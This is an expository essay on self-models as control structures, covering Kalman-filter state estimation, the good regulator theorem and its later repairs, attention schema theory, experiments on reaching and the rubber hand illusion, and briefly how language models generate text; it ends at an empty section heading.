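# Self-models as control structures in attention schema theory, robotics and language models

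## What it means for a self-model to control something

A self-model is an agent's internal representation of some part or state of itself. Examples include the brain's running record of where the arm is and a robot's learned description of its own joints. Neuroscientists and roboticists study self-models largely because many of them seem to have a practical use. An agent may control a limb, or its own attention, better if it has a model of it.

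To reach for a cup in the dark, a person needs to know where their hand is as well as where the cup stands. The muscle forces that carry a hand from the lap to the cup would send a hand already on the table past it. *The attention schema theory* (Webb and Graziano, 2015) describes a case in which something nudges the hand toward the cup, but the body schema (the model of the body's layout and position that guides movement) does not register the nudge. The motor system then selects forces that suit the old position, so the hand overshoots and may knock the cup over. The error comes entirely from the self-model, since the muscles work and the memory of the cup's position is correct.

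Darkness matters because sight can make up for a poor sense of limb position. *Does Proprioception Influence Human Spatial Cognition?* describes a woman known as GL who has lost proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are that comes from muscles, tendons, joints and skin. GL reached as accurately as other people when she could see, but she made larger errors than they did without vision.

### The parts of a control loop

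A control structure is a part of a system whose output keeps some quantity near a target. A household thermostat is the usual example, and it has nearly all the parts that matter. The room is the plant, the engineers' word for the thing under control. The thermometer is the sensor. The number on the dial, say 20 degrees, is the reference signal, or target value. The controller compares the thermometer's reading with the reference signal and switches the heater on or off. The heater warms the room, the thermometer registers the warmth, and the new reading goes back to the controller. This return path, called feedback, makes the arrangement a loop.

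Feedback corrects an error only after it appears, while feedforward control acts beforehand. For instance, a sensor on the outside wall detects a cold front, and the heating comes on before the room has cooled. This works only as well as the rule for setting the heat from the outdoor weather. If somebody leaves a window open, a purely feedforward system keeps supplying the wrong amount of heat because it doesn't measure the room's temperature. Most good controllers combine the two methods. Even a decent thermostat switches the heater off slightly early, since a hot radiator keeps warming the room.

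Human movement also combines feedback control with control that doesn't rely on feedback. According to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, people who have lost sensation from their limbs can still make well-practised movements surprisingly well, but they have marked deficits in feedback control. The two kinds of control are not fully separate, because these people also fail to produce some of the muscle patterns that normally start a quick elbow bend.

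The brain can't rely on its senses the way a thermostat can more or less rely on its thermometer. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: signals from the body arrive late, noise contaminates both commands and sensations, and the senses give only partial information. A controller with these problems needs a state estimate, its current best guess about the condition of the plant. The leading hypothesis is that the brain forms this estimate by combining the senses with a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the result of an action from the current state and the command.

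Engineers have a standard recipe for the combination, the Kalman filter:

ŝ(t+1) = A·ŝ(t) + B·a(t) + L(t)·[y(t) − C·ŝ(t)]

Here ŝ is the state estimate, a is the motor command and y is the sensory feedback. The first two terms are the forward model's prediction: A describes how the arm moves without a command, and B describes how a command changes that movement. C converts the estimate into the feedback expected if the estimate is right, so the square bracket is the difference between actual and expected feedback. L, the Kalman gain, determines how much this difference changes the estimate. If the prediction puts the hand 20 centimetres along its path while proprioception indicates 17, a gain of one third gives an estimate of 19. The estimate would stay at 20 with a gain of zero and move to 17 with a gain of one. For linear systems, the filter uses the gain that minimises the squared error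 of the estimate.

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested whether the brain does anything like this. Eight people each moved one hand in the dark 300 times. In each trial, a lamp lit the arm for two seconds and then went out. The person moved the hand left or right along a line until a tone sounded, then used a trackball in the other hand to place a cursor where the unseen thumb seemed to be. People overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 centimetres over the first second and then slowly shrank, while the scatter of the guesses grew for a second and then levelled off. A motor that pushed the hand along increased the overestimate, and one that resisted the hand reduced it.

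A Kalman filter reproduces this rise and fall in error. Just after the lamp goes out, the estimate is still good, so the filter relies more on the forward model, whose small errors accumulate. Later it gives more weight to the senses, which reduces the error. Estimates from motor commands alone, or from sensation alone, did not reproduce the pattern. Wolpert and colleagues deliberately made the simulated forward model exaggerate how strongly a force moves the arm, because people overshoot. The filter therefore explains the timing of the error but not why people overestimate in the first place.

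Graziano (2016) stresses in *Consciousness Engineered* that the internal model is useful but is only one part of a controller, and that some control survives when the model is faulty or missing.

### Estimating, target-setting and reporting

Self-models are partial, and one person can have several. *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* (Vallar, 2024) recounts how the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes distinguished several of them in 1911, including a "postural model of ourselves" that every movement updates and a model of the surface of the skin. They distinguished these two because a patient could point out on a diagram exactly where a pin had pricked the hand without knowing where the hand was in space.

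Self-models differ in function as well as in what they cover. An estimating self-model supplies an estimate of the agent's present state, as in the dark-reaching experiment. A target-setting self-model supplies the state the agent aims for, such as "hand around the cup", which describes the agent's body in a position it has not yet reached. A reporting self-model supplies what the agent says about itself, such as the answer to "where is your hand?"

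An estimate and a target can have the same content, but they differ in what should change when that content doesn't match the facts. Suppose both place the hand at the cup while the hand is still on the table. The estimate is wrong and feedback should revise it, whereas the target is fine and the hand should move. An estimate also leaves the choice of action open. Webb and Graziano make this point about the brain's model of the cup itself, which serves equally well for grasping the cup, reaching past it, or tossing a penny into it.

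A representation may do any one of these jobs without the others. Someone who resolves to sit up straight has a target for their posture but may have very little idea how far they are slumping. Graziano illustrates estimating without reporting with a thought experiment about a robot looking at an apple. The robot contains an internal model of the apple and another of itself, and it has a language interface that takes a question, searches these models and returns what it finds. Without the interface, the robot would be something like a rat, whose internal models still guide its behaviour although it cannot describe them.

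Conversely, an engineer could build a machine whose language interface searches a detailed self-description while something else controls its motors. Its answers about itself could be fluent, and even accurate, without affecting how it moves.

People show a milder version of this separation. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in synchrony, and the person then perceives the real hand as closer to the rubber one than it is. *The where of bodily awareness* describes a study in which Kammers and colleagues asked people in this state to point. They pointed accurately, both to the stroked hand with the other hand and with the stroked hand itself. Some neurological patients show a larger separation. *Visuo-proprioceptive recalibration and the sensorimotor map* summarises the neuropsychologist Jacques Paillard's argument from patients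 who use position information correctly to move but misperceive where their bodies are, and from others with the reverse problem. But the same paper also reports that shifting a finger's perceived position changed the excitability of the motor cortex area for that finger, so perception and movement probably don't use two completely separate models.

This complicates the experiment in the dark. Wolpert and colleagues could not measure the state estimate directly, so they inferred it from where people placed a cursor. Placing the cursor is a judgement about the hand, and is closer to a report than to a reach. If judgement and guidance can differ, part of the 0.9 centimetres may come from the judgement rather than from the state estimate.

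The three jobs are hardest to tell apart when the self-model consists of words, because the same sentence can do any of them. "I am a patient teacher" might be an accurate record of how someone's lessons go, a standard that restrains them when they start to lose their temper, or just something they say to other people. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, produce many such sentences.

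### When a self-model is epiphenomenal

Something is epiphenomenal when a process causes it but it has no effect on what the system does. Imagine a warning light on the dashboard of a driverless car. A heat sensor in the engine turns the light on, no person is there to see it, and no other part of the car takes any input from it. The light may be perfectly accurate. Unscrew the bulb and the car drives exactly as before. (The light does draw a little current, but nothing the car does depends on that.)

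Now suppose that the same heat sensor also starts a cooling fan a moment later. The light will always come on before the fan, so an observer could easily take it for part of the cooling system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives the example of a falling barometer, which is regularly followed by storms but doesn't cause them. It may even be true that the storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen, since both depend on the same air pressure. So a perfect correlation is not enough to establish a cause, and neither is a true statement that one event would not have happened without the other. Intervening on the suspected cause alone is far more informative. Somebody can unscrew the bulb while the engine is hot, or force the light on while the engine is cold, and see whether the fan starts.

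In the philosophy of mind, epiphenomenalists hold that physical events in the brain cause mental events, but that mental events have no physical effects. T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared the mind in 1874 to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. Webb and Graziano raise the same worry about awareness and answer it with attention schema theory, which holds that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention and is useful because it helps direct that attention. The puzzle is less deep for self-models in general. A body schema or a robot's joint model is a physical pattern of activity, and such patterns can have physical effects, so the only question is whether a given one does.

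One question is whether a role in control rules out being epiphenomenal. It seems to, since a part that helps keep a quantity on target has an effect. But an engineer can label a component "self-model" and install it in a loop that doesn't use its output. A component can also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to what it represents, as the dashboard light would if its warmth melted some wax. Another question is whether any self-model in a language model has a role in control, either among the model's internal states or in its descriptions of itself.

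### Neural networks and how to intervene on them

Language models and the controllers of many modern robots are neural networks. A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. Because the weights ordinarily stay the same from one input to the next, any estimate the network has of its own present condition would have to be in the activations.

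A policy is a learned mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. Almani and colleagues use the term for the rule that assigns a motor command to each estimated state of the body. The definition doesn't require a self-model, because a policy could give a suitable response to each situation without representing the agent. To find out whether training has produced such a representation, researchers have to examine the system's internal states and intervene on them.

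Ablation means disabling a component, for instance by setting some activations to zero, to see what the system can no longer do. An ablation is most informative when theory predicts the particular deficit in advance, because damage to almost any part of a complicated system will make something worse. For example, Wolpert and colleagues predicted that without sensory feedback, the error and scatter in people's estimates of their arm's position would keep growing, and that without the forward model, people would underestimate how far they had moved their arm.

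Activation steering can test whether part of a network's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers add a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to the activations to change what the network does. They often find the vector by recording activations on texts that display some trait and on texts that lack it, then subtracting one average from the other. If adding the vector for "I am unsure" makes a model check its work more often, later parts of the network are responding to that part of the activations. The result needs careful interpretation, because a large enough push can disturb a network in ways unrelated to what the vector is supposed to represent.

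A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate step selects one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, so each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. In most current designs, the network can also draw on the activations it computed for earlier tokens. If a model writes "I made a mistake in the second line", that sentence, unlike the dashboard light, is available to every later step. The later steps may still not use it, and the model may repeat the mistake.

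## When good control requires a model: the good regulator theorem and its repairs

Webb and Graziano rely on the claim that an agent cannot control its body or attention well without a self-model, which is stronger than the claim that a self-model may improve control. They argue that attention is complex and variable, that the brain has to control it, and that "an internal model is essential for efficient control". They conclude that the brain is "almost certain" to have an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention. If the premise about control were mathematically proven, researchers would need experiments only to find out what the schema is like.

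The theorem people cite for this premise comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) said that anyone designing a regulator (their word for a controller) must now make a model, and that the brain must model its environment. Their proof supports much less than this. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, list Conant and Ashby's paper among the inspirations for attention schema theory.

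### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that produces an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. At an airport, S might be the positions of the aircraft, R the control tower's instructions and Z what happens on the runway. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful when it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they measure this with Shannon entropy:

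H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes spread out. According to the theorem, among the regulators that reach the lowest possible entropy, the simplest one's action is a deterministic function of the system's state, so the same state always leads to the same action.

For the proof, suppose that in one particular state the regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always produced that one in that state, the distribution of outcomes would become more lopsided, which always lowers entropy. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state. It might still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary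 complexity, and removing it leaves a function from states to actions.

A small example shows how little a regulator must do to count as a model. Let the system be in state 1, 2 or 3 equally often, let the regulator produce any whole number from 0 to 3, and let the outcome be the state minus the action. A regulator that always produces 2 leaves three equally likely outcomes, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. A regulator that copies the state gets an outcome of 0 every time, so the entropy is zero. If it chose 1 or 2 with equal probability whenever the state was 1, the entropy would rise to 0.65 bits. The copier is therefore a simplest optimal regulator, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the system, although a piece of wire could do the same job.

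A regulator that always produces the state minus one does equally well, because the outcome is then always 1. Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, regardless of any reference signal. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which would count as excellent regulation by this measure. Harwood also points out that the best regulator may do the same thing whatever the state. If the outcome in the numerical example depended only on the action, always producing 2 would be optimal. A constant action is technically a function of the state, but it carries no information about the state.

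Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators might be just as successful without being models. They also noted that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that choosing among them could make almost any claim seem true.

A more serious gap is that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, as Wentworth (2021) observes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. This goes further than the feedforward control that Conant and Ashby, who thought feedback primitive, concentrated on. In their example, the brain temperature of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air rises without falling first because the skin has already detected the cold. A controller that has the exact state, however, has no use for an estimate of it, so the theorem assumes away the problem that the brain's estimates solve. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the theorem aside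 for neural networks partly because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages, first giving the regulator a sensor reading X instead of the state S itself. If X determines S, essentially the same proof shows that the action depends on X only through S. If the readings in the example were 1a, 1b, 2a and so on, where the letter doesn't affect the outcome, the simplest optimal regulator would treat 1a and 1b alike.

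The reading often leaves the state uncertain. For this case, Wentworth replaces lowest entropy with highest expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. The action then depends on X only through the Bayesian posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the reading. Two readings with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so responding to them differently gains nothing. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for lowest entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) has since proved a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge that minimises entropy.

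Even so, these results don't require the regulator to contain a model. A lookup table that pairs each reading with an action could satisfy them by behaving as though it had first estimated the state, without representing any probabilities.

The final stage adds a delay. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M and then loses access to X. Later a second message, Y, determines which task it faces. The regulator must choose an action using only M and Y, and the payoff depends on the action, the state and the task. Storage uses resources, so M should hold as little information as possible without reducing the payoff.

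Suppose a coloured light gives the first hint about the three states. Red means state 1 with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.1. Orange means state 1 with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.4. Green means state 3 for certain. If the only task is to name the likeliest state, the answer after both red and orange is "1", so the regulator can store the same mark for both. Suppose a second possible task is to accept or refuse a bet that pays 1 if the state is 1 and loses 3 otherwise. On average, the bet gains 0.6 after red and loses 0.6 after orange. Because either task could follow, the regulator has to store different marks for red and orange. If a pink light gave exactly the same probabilities as red, storing the difference between pink and red would not help with any task that depends on the state.

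The general proof has the same two parts. If two readings give the same posterior over the system's state, the same choice is best for both in every task, so the minimal summary M has the same value for both. If the posteriors differ and the range of tasks is rich enough, the two readings require different choices in at least one task, so M must have different values. M therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior, but it doesn't have to look like a set of probabilities. In the example, it could be any three marks, as long as the later machinery responds to each correctly.

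Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
3. Storing information is costly, and the regulator stores the minimum that optimal decisions allow.
4. Later information can select among many tasks, so that for any two different posteriors there is at least one task in which the best choice differs.

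Animals and many robots easily meet the second condition. Someone who sees a cup just before the lights go out has to remember where it is until they reach for it. Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the agent. A thermostat has one task, whereas a person may use the same estimate of the cup's position for many. But few people ever face a choice that depends on whether a probability is 60 or 60.1 per cent, so even a versatile agent could keep something coarser than the full posterior.

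The other two conditions are harder to meet. Storing memories uses a brain's resources, but that doesn't mean the brain stores only the minimum, and a robot with plenty of memory can keep the raw reading. No real agent is exactly optimal, and the proof does not establish how much of the posterior a merely good agent has to keep. It does show that a model is worth having when an agent is uncertain about its future tasks and has limited memory. This applies whether S is the position of a cup or of the agent's own hand.

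### Models that exist under an interpretation

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that also covers these machines. It doesn't assume that the machine is optimal or that storage carries a penalty, but it defines having a model differently.

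At each time step in their set-up, the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state updates. An observer specifies a "good set", the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a "regulating set", which the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

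For example, a thermostat might have two internal states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns off when its sensor registers 21 degrees or more, turns on at 19 or less, and otherwise stays as it is. It succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees. If it starts on at 19 degrees, the system cycles through on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20, then starts again. These four combinations are a regulating set.

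An observer can now read beliefs into the thermostat. In the regulating set, "on" occurs only with 19 or 20 degrees, so the observer can treat it as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs update sensibly. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20, and knew that the heater was running, would expect 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then registered 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", the belief that the room is at 20 or 21, which is consistent with that conclusion but less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow such forgetting. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as an agent whose beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied.

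The model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, and it holds the door open by being there. Under the theorem, an observer can attribute to it a belief about the door, but that belief can never change. At the other extreme, a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects has internal states that vary with the facts of the case, so the attributed model tracks those facts. Most machines that seem to lack a model probably fall between these extremes.

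The attributed beliefs also depend on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use. Two observers who decide differently may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat, although only some interpretations fit its physical cycle. But the model is not a separate part that an engineer could remove. Jamming the switch would affect the room, but it would not isolate the effect of the "belief".

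Virgo and colleagues draw an informal corollary that a system that regulates itself must have a model of its environment. Even when the observer defines success purely in terms of the agent's own state, such as an animal's body temperature, the construction pairs each state of the agent with a set of possible states of the environment. The construction therefore gives the animal beliefs about the weather but none about its own temperature, so self-regulation has not yet produced a self-model.

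The observer could get around this by moving the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is only the part of the brain that issues motor commands, the arm belongs to the environment, and the theorem implies that the agent has a model of the arm. Attention can be treated as part of the environment in the same way. But then the model of the environment counts as a model of the arm only because of where the observer chose to draw the boundary.

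### The internal model principle

Control engineering has a more exact relative of the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s. The principle is that, under suitable conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. If a room loses heat at a steady rate, a heater whose output is proportional to the gap between the target and actual temperatures will leave the room slightly cold, because with no gap it would supply no heat. If the output also depends on a running total of the gap, the total grows until the room reaches its target, then stays constant and keeps the heater replacing the lost heat. This running total is the controller's internal model of a constant disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave,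 a controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines four assumptions behind an abstract version of the principle. First, the environment runs by itself and disturbs the plant, which the controller observes. Second, from any starting point, the controller eventually brings the whole system to its target states and keeps it there. Third, once the system is on target, the controller runs without responding to the plant. Fourth, while the system is on target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

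Baltieri and colleagues consider the last two assumptions strong. The third fails for any controller that must keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin of its target, such as a person holding out an arm. They also show that an observer can interpret the controller as a Bayesian filter, a system that revises its beliefs as observations arrive, but that this filter effectively ignores its observations, like a Kalman filter with a gain of zero.

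The first three assumptions are enough for a theorem in which the controller models the entire system, including itself. A model here is only a mapping from the states of one system to the states of another that preserves how they change over time. This mapping takes the state of the whole system and picks out the controller's part of it, so the controller models itself only in the sense that it is in the state it is in. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that control requires a self-model in any stronger sense. Baltieri and colleagues stress that the mapping belongs to an outside designer's description and need not be a mechanism in the controller. With the fourth assumption, the controller models only the environment.

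A newer result drops the demand for perfect regulation. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, compares a system's output with the regulator on and off. Both the world W and the regulator R are computer programs, and a regulator is good if it makes the output x simpler, meaning that a shorter program could generate it. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens this description. Let M(W:R) be the number of bits that W and R share, which is how much shorter a description of the world becomes for someone who already has the regulator. If shorter programs are more probable beforehand, then for some constant C:

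P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

If the regulator shortens the output's description by 100 bits, for example, any particular pair that shares only 40 bits has a probability of at most C · 2⁻⁶⁰. No method can compute these description lengths exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating them with file-compression software. An ordinary on–off thermostat keeps no running total and never holds the temperature perfectly steady, so it fails the internal model principle's test. It can still share information with the room, because someone chose its switching temperatures to suit how quickly the room warms. That information sits in a fixed setting, but M(W:R) counts it the same way as a continually updated estimate of the room's condition.

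### What this means for the body and for attention

Applied to attention, Conant and Ashby's theorem requires only that the best control signal be a function of attention's current state. A direct connection from the attention system to its controller could meet this requirement without an attention schema. Researchers still cite the theorem for more than it proves. *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025) uses it to argue that a process that builds a model of the world must itself have a model. If something regulated that second model, the same reasoning would call for a third. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness but grants that regulation needs internal models. *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) more carefully proposes only that the brain "may need" a model of attention, as it needs one of the arm.

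Wentworth's version gives attention schema theory its best mathematical support. A brain would benefit from storing a compact estimate of its own attention if it couldn't tell directly what it was attending to, had to remember what it last knew about this, and might need the information for many purposes. The estimate could leave out neurons and synapses if no task depended on them, which fits Webb and Graziano's view that the schema is a sketch without mechanical detail. But an optimal summary would be as accurate as the evidence allowed, so the theorem doesn't explain why the schema would portray attention as non-physical. It also doesn't explain why people would be able to report what the schema contains.

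Experiments provide evidence that the brain makes such estimates for the arm, so researchers don't need a theorem to establish it. How useful such estimates are for attention depends largely on whether the controller can already get the information elsewhere. In the artificial agents that Piefke and colleagues trained, a learned attention schema was most useful when the agent could not easily infer its own attention from what it was looking at.

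## How the brain uses a model of the body to guide movement

Sensory delay alone would force the brain to estimate where the arm is. If a hand moves at 1 metre per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds means its sensed position lags 10 centimetres behind its true position. *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* puts the delay in using vision to correct a movement at 100 to 300 milliseconds, so the gap could reach 30 centimetres. Muscles also have stretch sensors, but their signal mixes the muscle's length with how fast that length is changing, and the brain has to work out joint angles from the mixture.

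If the brain steered a reach by feedback alone and stopped the hand when the senses showed it at the cup, the hand would already be 10 centimetres too far because sensory signals arrive late. As the arm pulled back, the senses would still show the hand beyond the cup after it had returned, so the arm would keep pulling and overshoot in the other direction. People overcorrect a shower's temperature in much the same way when the hot water takes several seconds to come through. Gentler corrections reduce the swinging but make the reach slow. Even the arm's quick reactions to a sudden push take about 50 milliseconds to begin, and according to *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations Suggest a Rapid Update*, delays of tens of milliseconds are enough to destabilise corrections.

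### From motor command to position estimate

The usual proposal is that the brain avoids these errors by keeping a copy, called an efference copy, of each command it sends to the muscles. The forward model combines this copy with the latest state estimate to predict where the arm will be and what the senses should register there. The prediction is ready before any sensation from the movement arrives, so the brain can begin to brake the arm in time. When the sensation does arrive, the brain uses it to correct the estimate, as a Kalman filter does.

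Because sensory signals are delayed, a sensation that arrives now reflects the state of the arm a moment ago. The brain needs to compare it with its prediction for that moment, then use the difference to correct its estimate of the arm's current state. *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* (2026) simulates two people reaching together and accounts for a visual delay of 110 milliseconds by giving each controller a record of earlier states in steps of 10 milliseconds.

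How far the estimate should move depends on how reliable the prediction and the sensation are. The Kalman filter measures this by variance, the average squared error. For a hand moving along a line, with the delay left out, the correction takes three short equations:

L = V_pred / (V_pred + V_sense)

ŝ_new = ŝ_pred + L · (y − ŝ_pred)

V_new = (1 − L) · V_pred

Here ŝ_pred is the predicted position, y is the sensed position, L is the gain, and each V is a variance. Suppose the forward model predicts that the hand is 20 centimetres along its path, with a variance of 4, while proprioception places it at 23 centimetres, with a variance of 12. The gain is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way from 20 to 23, to 20.75 centimetres. Its variance is 0.75 × 4, or 3, so the combined estimate is more reliable than either source.

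As the hand moves, small errors in the forward model add new uncertainty. If each step adds 1 to the variance, the next prediction again has a variance of 4, and the gain stays at 0.25 from then on. If sensory feedback stops, nothing removes the added uncertainty. After nine steps the variance has risen from 3 to 12, and the prediction is no better than proprioception was.

The arithmetic assumes that the two sources make unrelated errors and that neither errs consistently in one direction. If proprioception always placed the hand 3 centimetres too far along, the filter would still calculate a variance of 3 and so underestimate its error.

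### Evidence that the brain predicts

When someone lifts or swings a small object, their grip tightens in step with the load on their fingers. If it tightened only after the object started slipping, it would lag behind the load. Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999), in *Computational nature of human adaptive control during learning of reaching movements*, cite this as an example of behaviour that suggests a forward model.

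The experiment in which people judged the position of an unseen thumb is weaker evidence for a forward model than it first seems. *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information* presents a model that produces a similar rise and fall in the error without an efference copy or a forward model. The model assumes that the perceptual system predicts the hand's position without using the motor command, by shifting its apparent position forward to make up for sensory delay, as it might for any moving object.

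Patient JD provides a better test of whether the command matters. She had lost much of her sense of limb position but could still reach accurately to a visible target without seeing her hand. In a task from *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand* (Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel, 2008), JD's hand first went to a landmark, and she then reached from there to a final target without vision. This second reach was accurate when she had moved her hand to the landmark herself, but severely impaired when someone else had moved it there.

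The Kalman equations account for this pattern. With such poor proprioception, V_sense is very large and the gain is close to zero, so the estimate is almost entirely the forward model's prediction. Only an active movement supplies an efference copy for that prediction. The case isn't conclusive, because JD may have kept some proprioception, and working muscles may have sent clearer signals than relaxed ones. Prediction also doesn't fully replace sensation, since GL, the woman without proprioception, made larger errors when she couldn't see.

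### Learning to move against a new force

The brain can also learn how the arm behaves under new conditions. In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) asked eight people to make 10-centimetre reaches while gripping the handle of a robot arm. The robot's motors pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. For example, a hand moving to the right at 0.3 metres per second met a force of about 4.5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, partly against the movement and partly across it. The robot did not push on a hand at rest, so people had no warning of the force when it first appeared, on random trials.

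At first the hand veered off course and then hooked back towards the target. Over 1,000 practice movements, the paths straightened until they looked much like ordinary reaches. By the end, many people said they no longer felt the force.

Stiffening the arm would help keep the hand on a straight path even if the person hadn't learned the force. To test for learning, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi switched the force off in 24 of every 250 practice movements, chosen at random, and hid the cursor that showed where the hand was. The hand veered the other way, roughly mirroring the original error, and this after-effect grew with practice. A stiff arm would have gone straight, so people must have been pushing in advance against a force they expected.

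They then moved each person's arm to an area where the person had never felt the force, and the after-effects appeared there too. A lookup table pairing each practised hand movement with its force would not have produced them. To find out what carried over, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi used two kinds of force. One depended on the velocity of the hand through space, and the other on the velocities of the shoulder and elbow. The two forces were almost identical in the practice area but nearly unrelated in the new one. What people had learned carried over in a form closer to joints and muscles than to directions in space. The brain seems to have learned the machine's push as a change in how the arm works.

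Engineers call this an inverse model because it works in the opposite direction from a forward model, starting with a desired movement and supplying the forces needed to produce it. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi describe theirs as a model of the ideal controller for the arm rather than of the arm itself. The after-effects are strong evidence that the brain anticipates forces, but they don't establish that it predicts sensations. The two kinds of model probably work together, because an inverse model needs information about the current state, as Almani and colleagues point out.

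### Body schema and body image

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) divide the body schema into a description of the body's shape and current posture, and a set of predictions about how it will move. They propose the attention schema by analogy to the body schema. Many researchers contrast the body schema with the body image, a more lasting representation that draws on stored knowledge and past experience. On this view, people use the schema to move and the image to judge or describe their bodies.

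Some of the evidence for the distinction comes from people with brain damage. Patients with "numbsense" cannot consciously feel a touch on the affected hand, but *On Feeling and Reaching* reports that they point to the touched spot more accurately than chance. *Specificity and coherence of body representations* (Kammers, Longo and colleagues, 2009) describes the reverse problem in people with autotopagnosia, who can feel a touch and say where it is but cannot guide a movement to it without vision.

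Researchers can look for the same split in healthy people using the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1998. If the illusion altered the estimate that guides movement, reaches should miss, as they do after an unnoticed nudge. If the brain places the hand 5 centimetres too far to the left, the hand should land 5 centimetres to the right of the target.

Kammers and colleagues tested this in *The Rubber Hand Illusion in Action* (2009), which reported the accurate pointing described earlier. Their summary, reproduced by Bownds (2008) in *Knowing where and knowing how to get there*, adds that the illusion survived the movements. After reaching with the stroked hand, people still judged it to be too close to the rubber one.

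The 2009 video experiment in *Specificity and coherence of body representations* measured the difference. Twelve people watched a live video of their hidden right hand while its index finger moved for a minute. The image was displaced to the middle of the body, and it ran either almost in time with the finger or half a second late. Afterwards people read off a ruler where their fingertip seemed to be, or pointed quickly at a target with the same unseen hand. The table gives the average shift towards the video hand. For pointing, Kammers and colleagues inferred the shift from the error at the end of the movement.

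| Measure | Video in time | Video late |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement on the ruler | 5.3 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Fast pointing | 0.4 cm | 0.9 cm |

The in-time video moved the judgements by an extra 4.3 centimetres. The pointing differed slightly in the opposite direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment with 12 people could miss a slight effect, but these results varied too little for it to have missed one near 4 centimetres.

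Kammers, Verhagen and colleagues, in *Is This Hand for Real?*, tried to interfere with the judgements by applying 20 minutes of magnetic stimulation to the left inferior parietal lobule, an area towards the back of the brain. They compared this with sham stimulation in the same 13 people. The real stimulation reduced the illusion's effect on people's first judgement of hand position by about 40 per cent. It did not change where their fast reaches landed or how strongly they felt that the rubber hand was theirs. This links the area to the judgements, but it is only weak evidence that reaching doesn't depend on the area, because the illusion hadn't shifted the reaches even without the real stimulation.

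### When the illusion does affect movement

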